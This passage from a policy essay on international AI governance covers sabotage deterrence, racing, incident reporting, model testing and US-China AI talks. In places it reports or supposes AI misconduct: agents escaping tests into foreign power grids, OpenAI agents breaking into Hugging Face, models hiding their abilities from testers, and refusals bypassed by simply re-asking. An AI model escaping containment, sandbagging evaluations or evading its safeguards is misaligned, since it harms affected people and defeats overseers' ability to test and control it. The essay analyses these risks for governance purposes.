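Each side's willingness to sabotage must therefore be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The states must also agree on how a conflict could escalate, so that nobody mistakes interference with a training run for the start of a war. Finally, they must agree on which projects are destabilising and which are ordinary services. Inspections could help with this, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day carry them out and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied.

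Hendrycks and colleagues say that all this needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, because states only have to recognise the situation they are in. That seems optimistic, since a common list of forbidden projects and a system of inspections are much of what a treaty would contain. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have no such understanding about AI projects. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability".

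The nuclear analogy has other weaknesses. AI development is digital and, unlike a missile launch, difficult to detect, and private companies do most of it. A company might use the same data centre to answer hospitals' questions by day and train a more powerful model at night. Developers already use AI in their research, so there may be no clear moment when a project becomes destabilising.

Sabotage may also reward whoever acts first. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first still expects devastating retaliation, but a state that disables its rival's AI project might take the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting a large data centre from attack would be extremely costly, which puts sabotage close to the most dangerous case in Jervis's table. If Norvia believes its project is 98 per cent safe, it will probably see Calderra's sabotage as an attempt to steal its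 lead rather than as self-defence.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to limit the damage from sabotage, such as building data centres far from cities and using cyberattacks instead of missiles. They also argue that the alternatives are worse. Removing all restrictions would help terrorists. A voluntary pause would probably fail, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. An American attempt to monopolise superintelligence would be visible from space and would provoke China. Their argument against seeking a monopoly is stronger than their argument that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

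### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest example of a government trading safety for speed is Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum to the American armed forces, in which he accepted imperfect alignment, and possibly less testing, in order to move faster. Khlaaf and Myers West had warned against a similar policy the year before.

Worry about losing to China has also often weighed against regulation in American civilian policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose the race to China. The measure did not become law. A year later, the same worry led Trump to shelve the first version of an order on testing new models, and the version he signed gave the government less time with each model.

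But speed has not always come first. The export order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. The administration has also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which would be odd if winning the race mattered more than anything else. The United States has given up some speed to protect itself from spies and hackers, and some of its lead for commercial reasons, but it has given up much less to prevent accidents or loss of control.

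Abiri finds a similar but narrower trade-off in China. When regulators finished their generative AI rules in 2023, they dropped a blanket licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies could not realistically meet, but kept the security assessments and content controls. Abiri admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Beijing makes such decisions in private. China has since strengthened its warnings about AI, but in September 2026 it still rejected American calls to slow down.

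The EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems is weaker evidence of a race because legislators gave practical reasons for the delay, though the Commission does want Europe to become a global leader in AI.

Another prediction from the example of Norvia and Calderra is that a careful government will relax its rules because a rival has looser ones. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, gave almost exactly this reason in January 2025. He wrote that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI, which had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. He thought China obviously would not.

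China had regulated generative AI with binding rules since 2023. Sacks was right that China had not copied Biden's order, since the Chinese rules focused on content and Biden's order on dangerous capabilities. But the Chinese rules held companies back too, as Baidu had found. Officials who think a rival has no rules may drop their own because of a difference that is partly imaginary. An accurate comparison of the two countries' rules would remove one bad reason to hurry, though it would not end their rivalry.

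## Whether differing policies leave gaps and cause misunderstanding

Differences between national AI policies can contribute to danger even when governments aren't racing one another. A country with loose rules might release a model that harms people everywhere. A government might mistake another country's accident for an attack, or approve a dangerous model that another country's tests would have caught. However, some policy differences make the world safer.

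### The weakest link

Suppose five countries can each build a model dangerous enough to harm all five. In four of them the chance of a harmful release is 1 per cent a year, and in the fifth, which has looser rules, it is 10 per cent. If the releases are independent, the chance of a year without any harmful release is 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 86.5 per cent, which leaves about a 13.5 per cent chance of at least one.

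| | Risk within a year | Risk within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 13.5% | 77% |
| The four careful countries halve their risk | 11.8% | 71% |
| The fifth country cuts its risk to 1% | 4.9% | 39% |

Even if the four careful countries eliminated their own risk, they would still face the fifth country's 10 per cent risk. They would gain much more from helping the fifth country to improve.

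Releases may not be independent, because developers copy one another's methods and could all overlook the same danger. The present yearly risk would be 10 per cent if the careful countries' bad years always coincided with the fifth country's, and 14 per cent if no two countries ever had a bad year together. That range becomes 10 to 12 per cent if the four careful countries halve their risk, and 1 to 5 per cent if the fifth catches up with them, so improving the fifth country is better however much the bad years overlap.

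It is less safe to assume that one country's risk stays the same when others change their rules. Stricter rules in the four countries could drive risky work into the fifth. If that raised the fifth country's risk from 10 per cent to just under 12, the total would return to 13.5 per cent, its level before the four tightened their rules.

The fifth country also has to be capable of building a dangerous model, which rules out most countries with weak AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding rules in its sample, although three of the four have relatively little AI capacity. Places with stronger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary measures. The study doesn't establish that this pattern holds generally, but if it does, the country whose weak rules undermine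 the others is more likely to be a leading AI power than a little-known country with lax laws.

### Do developers move to avoid rules?

OpenAI has warned, Abiri notes, that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI was arguing against compliance requirements, so it had a reason to stress the danger. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses "regulatory flight" to describe companies choosing not to develop a technology in a region with strict rules.

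Companies have more reason to move abroad when moving is easy. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines start-ups that raised money by selling digital tokens online. After American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017, these start-ups had an incentive to shift their sales to Europe, and could do so easily because buyers anywhere could take part. A frontier AI laboratory can't move as easily because it needs specialised staff, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips.

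Some Chinese companies have nevertheless moved their training abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a data centre operator in Singapore calls the arrangement "all legally compliant". The gap these companies found between national policies was in export controls. They wanted better chips, and there is no sign that they were looking for weaker safety rules.

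The AI start-up Manus had other reasons to move. It left Beijing for Singapore in the summer of 2025, almost immediately after the US Treasury questioned a $75 million American investment in the company, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). Gordon (2026) adds in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that becoming Singaporean could have helped it obtain Nvidia's processors. But the move did not free Manus from its home government, and when Meta agreed to buy the company, China blocked the sale. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, explains that Beijing worries about deals that hide a company's Chinese origins while its value still depends on Chinese talent and research.

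Companies sometimes move towards stricter rules. The start-up Langdock moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany because it hopes to become a "European hyperscaler" (a very large cloud provider), according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026).

A company that wants European customers also gains little by leaving Europe, because the AI Act would still apply to it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a passage from the Act's preamble explaining that this rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the law.

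There is little evidence that frontier developers relocate to escape AI safety rules. But they have faced few strict rules so far, since the EU's strictest are either newly enforceable or postponed. More companies might move once strict rules begin to cost them money.

### Models travel more easily than companies

A criminal who wants a model with fewer restrictions can download one without leaving the country. The safeguards in such models are weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, British testers simply asked again. The model is also very cheap to run. One long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for two of Anthropic's older closed models, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

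Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) found people of all skill levels on cybercrime forums exploring models they could run themselves, to avoid moderation and account bans. But *The Agentic Era Arrives*, from the same security company, calls this use "aspirational but limited". Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell customised models and AI hacking services, so the obstacles may be shrinking.

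Many attackers still prefer American models, even though the companies that run them watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Other criminals used stolen access keys to run Claude at their victims' expense. These cases show that some attackers will risk being caught to use a more capable or convenient model. But Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so we can't tell from its cases how many attackers have switched to others.

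Open-weight models also take away much of a government's influence over developers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers dealing with criminals who were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model that their own government had funded. The officials could at least put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In the second half, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, which made that pressure useless.

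Differing policies explain only part of this danger. The United States, the EU and Britain all let developers publish a model's weights without prior approval, and China's registration rules mainly concern services offered to its own public. The gap would remain even if every country adopted the same one of these policies.

### From an accident to retaliation

Differences in how governments classify and report accidents could be dangerous even if no developer moved and no criminal downloaded anything. Norvia and Calderra, the two invented states, could come to blows like this:

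1. A Norvian company is testing an AI agent, which breaks out of the test and into the computers that run Calderra's power grid.
2. Calderran engineers trace the intrusion to Norvia. It looks exactly like sabotage by a foreign military.
3. The Norvian company records a testing fault. No rule requires it to tell a foreign government, and it doesn't tell its own.
4. Calderra's ministers ask Norvia's security adviser for an explanation. She honestly denies that Norvia has attacked anyone.
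5. The ministers don't believe her, and the agent is still active. They order a cyberattack on the Norvian servers.
6. Norvia's government knows that it did nothing, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates.

Calderra publishes its failures, and its ministers may assume that Norvia does too. Suppose they initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect Norvia to report 90 per cent of accidents within a day. An attacker would report nothing. After a day of silence, they would put the chance of an attack at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91 per cent. If they knew that Norvia never reports accidents, the silence would not change their estimate from 50 per cent. So the difference in reporting rules does most damage when one side doesn't know about it.

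Real reporting rules differ too. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, while the American order of June 2026 does not. Xiao worries that the United States and China could misread a false warning or an unintended cyber operation as deliberate, because they distrust each other and might have little time to investigate.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how people would respond to such uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. The participants played the president's senior advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible, but the participants later learned that AI agents outside anyone's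 control had done it.

The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made them favour more aggressive responses.

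These exercises show how damaging a wrong guess could be, but not how often real officials would guess wrong, because the designers wrote the confusion into the scenario and all the participants were advising the American side. The participants also identified steps a government could usefully take while it investigated, whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

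*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied accidents more directly by having three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Occasionally the software replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 games, and opponents read them as deliberate.

This is weak evidence about human leaders. The opponent saw only the aggressive move, so the rules of the game made the mistake hard to avoid. The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* accepts the purpose of the accidents but criticises how Payne designed and interpreted them. Payne also cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The results would matter more if governments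 relied on such models for advice.

Cold War history gives some reason for optimism, since governments often managed to de-escalate under high pressure (*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026). The same paper warns that AI-generated disinformation could make this harder, but adds that AI could also improve early warning and crisis communication. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds it unclear whether AI will make attackers harder to identify, because several attackers might use the same AI tools and leave similar traces, but AI could also help investigators combine evidence faster.

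*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that researchers have barely tested the claim that AI makes crises more dangerous. We have learned little from real accidents so far. No government retaliated when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but both companies are based in the United States. The same break-in at a Chinese power company would have been a much harder test of restraint.

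Some of the confusion would arise within a single country. In the European exercises, officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Emergency contact points between governments would help only if the person who answered knew what had happened.

### Tests that don't carry over

Governments can also create gaps by relying on safety tests that measure different things. At least three organisations have tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

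| Tester | What it found |
|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | At hacking, it matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier |
| CAISI, the American testing centre | It was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models |
| SaferAI, a nonprofit | It refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received |

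The British finding sounds more worrying than CAISI's, but the two are compatible because AI can advance a lot in a few months. SaferAI's finding, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, also covers which requests the model refuses. A weak model that refuses nothing may be fairly harmless, and so may a capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests. An official who saw only capability results or only refusal results could therefore badly misjudge how dangerous a model is.

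Allies can avoid this problem by testing together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a British cyber range, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

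The two institutes could run only some of their tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. Officials in London and Washington still had the same results and knew the same limitations, which would not have been true if each side had received only a one-line verdict from the other.

Repeating a test is often cheap. At published prices, ten attempts at the simulated attack with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500. Designing a realistic network and hiring people who can interpret the results cost much more, so a small country that has to build everything itself may have no independent test. Officials in the European exercises had no reliable way to evaluate FlowGPT and had to depend on its developer's assessment.

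### The case for keeping some differences

A good reason not to make every country use the same test is that independent tests are unlikely to all miss the same dangerous model. If five countries share one test that misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, together they miss 20 per cent. If they use five independent tests that each miss 20 per cent, all five will miss the same dangerous model only about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵).

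The benefit depends on what countries do with the results. Suppose a Norvian company's model passes Norvia's test but fails Calderra's. If Norvia ignores Calderra's result and the company publishes the weights, people in Calderra can still download the model. Only the test in the developer's own country would then count, and the countries would again miss 20 per cent.

The five tests are also unlikely to be fully independent. Some models reportedly hide their abilities from testers, and a model that could recognise any test might fool all five countries. If 10 per cent of dangerous models could do this, the five tests together would miss at least that many, which is half as many as one test misses but hundreds of times more than the 0.03 per cent that independent tests would miss. Countries would gain more from tests that work in different ways than from five sets of similar questions.

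More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, about 23 per cent of harmless models will trigger at least one of the five tests (1 − 0.95⁵). If a single alarm permanently blocked a release, developers could fairly complain, and governments might start to ignore alarms. It would be more sensible for an alarm to trigger a closer investigation.

Different policies also let governments learn from one another. South Korea has a framework law on AI, while Japan and Singapore rely mainly on voluntary tools. Researchers could compare how many harmful incidents each country has and how much its rules cost. The EU's AI Act provides for smaller experiments called regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and try out AI under official supervision. But *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies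 may choose whichever country's sandbox seems least strict. Researchers would then have trouble telling whether a sandbox's results came from its rules or from the kind of companies it attracted.

An experiment is useful only if someone measures the results and can correct a mistake. A government can replace a poor rule for labelling AI-generated pictures the following year, but it can't get dangerous model weights back after allowing their release, so the other countries would learn from its mistake too late.

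Agreement can be dangerous too, because every country might agree on a bad standard. The American tests under the June order measure only hacking ability. If all governments had tested frontier models only this way, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might have passed everywhere. A shared standard can also be hard to change once many governments have to approve each revision.

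### Which differences do harm

A difference between two countries' policies is most dangerous when the resulting harm can cross borders and nobody can undo it.

| Difference | Effect on other countries' security |
|---|---|
| One country allows the release of dangerous model weights that others would block | Harmful, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them |
| Countries report AI accidents differently and don't know it | Harmful, because silence can look like guilt |
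| Countries use different tests | Useful if they share and act on alarms; harmful if each accepts the other's "pass" without knowing what it means |
| Countries use different words for the same danger | Mostly harmless once officials have compared definitions |
| Countries have different rules on AI in recruitment or labels on generated pictures | Mostly harmless to others' security, though it costs companies money |
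| Countries try different rules for risks they can reverse | Useful if someone compares the results |

When a government keeps its exact test questions secret, other countries are less likely to copy the test's blind spots. But if it also hides that a model failed, other countries lose the warning that makes a separate test valuable to them.

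## Ways to reconcile national policies

Governments can deal with the most dangerous differences between their AI policies without making the rest of those policies alike. If Calderra might mistake a Norvian accident for an attack, the two governments mainly need to agree on who calls whom. If Calderra worries that Norvia will let a company publish dangerous model weights, a phone line won't help, and Calderra needs a promise it can check.

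| Option | What governments must agree on first | Trust needed | How cheating would show | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | Which terms matter | Very little | A government publicly uses a word in another sense | Yes, by the US and the EU |
| Emergency contacts and incident notices | What counts as an incident, who answers and how fast | Some | Another country traces an unreported incident to its source | The US and China agreed to it in September 2026 |
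| Joint testing | Which model, which test and what to publish | Moderate | Other testers can't reproduce the result | Yes, mostly among allies |
| Mutual recognition of test results | A common standard, and who may test | High | An approved model fails a test elsewhere | For computer security products |
| Agreed limits | Exactly what is forbidden | High, if breaches are hard to see | Often only through spying, leaks or accidents | For decisions to use nuclear weapons |
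| Verified treaty | Limits, counting rules, inspections and penalties | Less trust in promises, but more in inspectors | Inspectors find it | For chemical weapons, not for AI |

### What the options involve

The United States and the EU published a joint list of 65 AI terms in 2023 and revised it the following year. Rivals find it difficult even to agree on terms. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after the two leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of their new talks, which the United States calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls the "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in the name of a meeting but could do harm in a treaty. Researchers use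 "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a limit on it might cover every chatbot if the word is read as meaning AI in general, or nothing yet built if it is read as researchers use it.

An emergency contact helps only if the caller provides something an attacker wouldn't. Suppose Calderra's ministers think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and Norvia calls to say it was an accident. If governments say this after 95 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of attacks, the call should lower the ministers' estimate of the chance of an attack only to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.95), or about 39 per cent. Now suppose Norvia also sends the AI agent's logs and a way to shut it down, which governments do after 95 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks. The estimate should then fall to 5 per cent. The other government also has to take the call. When the United States shot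 down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined.

American and Chinese testers could jointly test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 by each downloading it, running the same tasks and comparing results. To test a closed model, they would depend on the developer, which might supply a version that behaves better than the one it sells.

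Mutual recognition goes further, since a government accepts a foreign test result without repeating the test. About 30 countries, including the United States but not China, do this for security tests of products such as firewalls and smart cards, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Even these mostly friendly governments decided in 2014 to limit automatic recognition to fairly basic evaluations and to products tested against jointly written requirements. Tests of frontier models change much faster than tests of smart cards, so mutual recognition of frontier model tests seems a long way off.

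Limits without inspections can be hard to evaluate, even afterwards. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye found fewer Chinese break-ins, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

A verified treaty would replace some of this guesswork with inspections. Suppose one of a country's 100 large data centres was breaking the treaty. If inspectors visited 10 of them each year, chosen at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching that site in the first year and a 41 per cent chance within five years (1 − 0.9⁵). That might deter a government building up a stockpile over decades, but an AI developer could finish a forbidden model in months. Inspectors would need to visit more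 often or have equipment that monitors the chips continuously, and they would still have to find undeclared data centres.

Some diplomats want a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to reconcile national AI policies. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded at a UN conference, former American official R. David Edelman calls the idea powerful but doubts that one organisation could do the whole job. International bodies may be even slower than governments, and they often exclude companies, which build most AI.

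### What the summits produced

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not enforceable, but the summit led to the regular international scientific report, and Britain and the United States announced national testing institutes at about the same time.

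At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. This promise is more useful than a general commitment to safety because outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, though they can't as easily check whether the company follows it.

Agreement between governments then weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a text calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, but it contained no concrete commitments. Governments signed mostly because the text was easier to accept, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that agreement had recovered.

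The G7, a group of large democracies, changed in a similar way. In 2023, under Japan's leadership, it wrote a code of conduct that asked developers to test models and report on their risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later set up a public reporting system, and about 20 companies and other organisations filed the first reports in 2025. The G7 leaders' statement that year focused on prosperity and left out the word "safety". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by the 2026 meeting, participants were discussing an American-led coalition to shape AI rules.

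National testing institutes have produced more practical results. Ten governments, not including China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. By July 2025 members had run three joint testing exercises, the last on AI agents working in several languages. These exercises help testers tell whether a difference in results comes from their methods or from the model. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suited the American government, which had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's title, and it describes the members' joint work fairly well.

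The UN includes the countries that the network leaves out. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly provided for a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, but not for binding rules. So the lasting products are the panel and a regular meeting where small countries can question large ones. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which limits how far the UN can reconcile American policy with that of other countries.

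### The American and Chinese talks

The first official talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, and the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted to discuss AI's most extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the subject as military AI, so American accounts differ on what the meeting was for. Ryan Hass, who used to handle China policy at the White House, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. The two sides never held a second round under Biden.

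Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 revived interest, and MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

China and the US held the first round of AI talks in September, as part of trade negotiations in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gave the talks the attention of senior officials, but it also put AI alongside tariffs in a forum where each side expects to trade concessions.

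During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such communications could help if an AI accident is at first mistaken for a military attack. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

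According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, Chinese negotiators had found the September schedule very tight and wanted to take up specific problems in November. One was how to grade risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Another was which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government doesn't report one. A channel would be of little use without answers to these questions. California's 2025 law on frontier models is one possible starting point. It gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, but 15 days would be far too slow for ministers deciding whether to retaliate.

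Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November, reported by Reuters in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests agree.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said AI should remain under human control. Trump said the same day that he opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

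One report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), goes further, saying that the leaders agreed on basic safeguards. It names none, and Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, so the report is weak evidence of a new commitment. It is also unclear whether the officials held their separate November round. By early December, the firm result was therefore an agreement to have a channel, without published rules for using it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

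### What the talks should cover

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, wanted a modest technical exchange. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who warned that accidents could look like attacks, wanted something broader.

| | MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Regular meetings of technical experts, with no bargaining | A joint technical working group, plus contact points between agencies |
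| Subjects | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure | Misuse and malfunctions, but also fraud, child protection and jobs |
| Limits on conduct | None until the two sides trust each other more | Voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity |
| Export controls | Keep them out of the talks | Avoid new restrictions just before a meeting |
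| Emergencies | Perhaps a promise to get in touch about urgent developments | Named contacts first, and a fuller crisis system later |

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan. Each government tells the other how it tests models and reduces risks, then adopts whatever it finds useful from the other's methods. Neither makes its own precautions depend on the other's. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked in a similar way, because each government already wanted people to decide whether to use them.

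Parallel action suits dangers that each country can reduce for itself. An American laboratory that learns a better way to test for deception benefits from using it, whatever Chinese laboratories do. Parallel action works less well if a precaution would make a developer lose its lead. In the earlier example of a race, Calderra would take precautions only if it expected Norvia to do the same, and it could not tell from Norvia's testing methods what Norvia intended to do.

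Others therefore want more. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who favours agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men are asking for too much too soon, and the slow progress since July supports that view.

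Xiao's contact points still deserve priority. They need little trust, don't require either country to slow down, and address the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack. The working group would make them more useful, because the person who answers a call has to understand what an escaped agent can do. Xiao points out that much of this knowledge is in companies and universities, while government has the authority to act. The expert delegations that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend could help bring that knowledge to officials.

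Neither proposal would do much about dangerous open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese researchers to work on making such models more secure, but they advise Washington not to press China to restrict them. China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the United States doesn't restrict its own open models either. Their advice is probably right for a first round of talks, but it leaves out one of the policy gaps most likely to hurt other countries. Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Even a minimum agreement on that could apply to both open and closed models.

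### Whether talks are a trap

Sceptics think a rival can use talks to buy time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) reads China's overall approach to the May summit this way, as an effort to gain strategic space and head off new tariffs and export controls. Xiao's request that Washington avoid new restrictions before a meeting would fit that reading. If another meeting is always coming up, such requests could delay restrictions indefinitely.

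So far the talks haven't had that effect. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still met. A government also gains little from delay if neither side has to stop anything during the talks. This is a good argument for keeping the dialogue separate from export controls, though holding the first round inside trade negotiations made that harder.

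Some Chinese commentators are suspicious too. Asia Times (2026) reports their view that Washington sought talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The November restrictions are unlikely to have changed their minds.

Sceptics also worry that talks help a rival to gather information. A list of test questions about biological weapons reveals what the testers know and what they haven't thought of. Singer, who supports talks, would let the two sides discuss how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialist biological knowledge they have fed into models. Singer also wants officials to ask AI companies what is safe to disclose, while bearing in mind the companies' own interests. Officials could also share testing methods more freely than the scores of unreleased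 models, except when a score reveals an urgent danger. Scores could show that the race is close, which can tempt the leader to take less care.

### A chemical success and a biological failure

Governments have faced similar problems with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is one of the better results. It bans chemicals by purpose, so a factory may make thiodiglycol for ink but not for mustard gas. Companies declare production above set amounts, and international inspectors visit to check.

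Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets, so negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention consulted them, and governments ran trial inspections before finishing the text. The convention lets a factory cover sensitive equipment or papers as long as it addresses the inspectors' concerns another way. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

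Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention don't always declare all their chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using them. The convention also allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Inspections exposed some cheating, but members still had to decide what to do about it.

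The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create it, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but the United States had no right to inspect it, and outside scientists disagreed for years about whether the meat was to blame. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

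Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. AI laboratories could make the same objections, with some justification, to inspectors who wanted to examine a model's weights.

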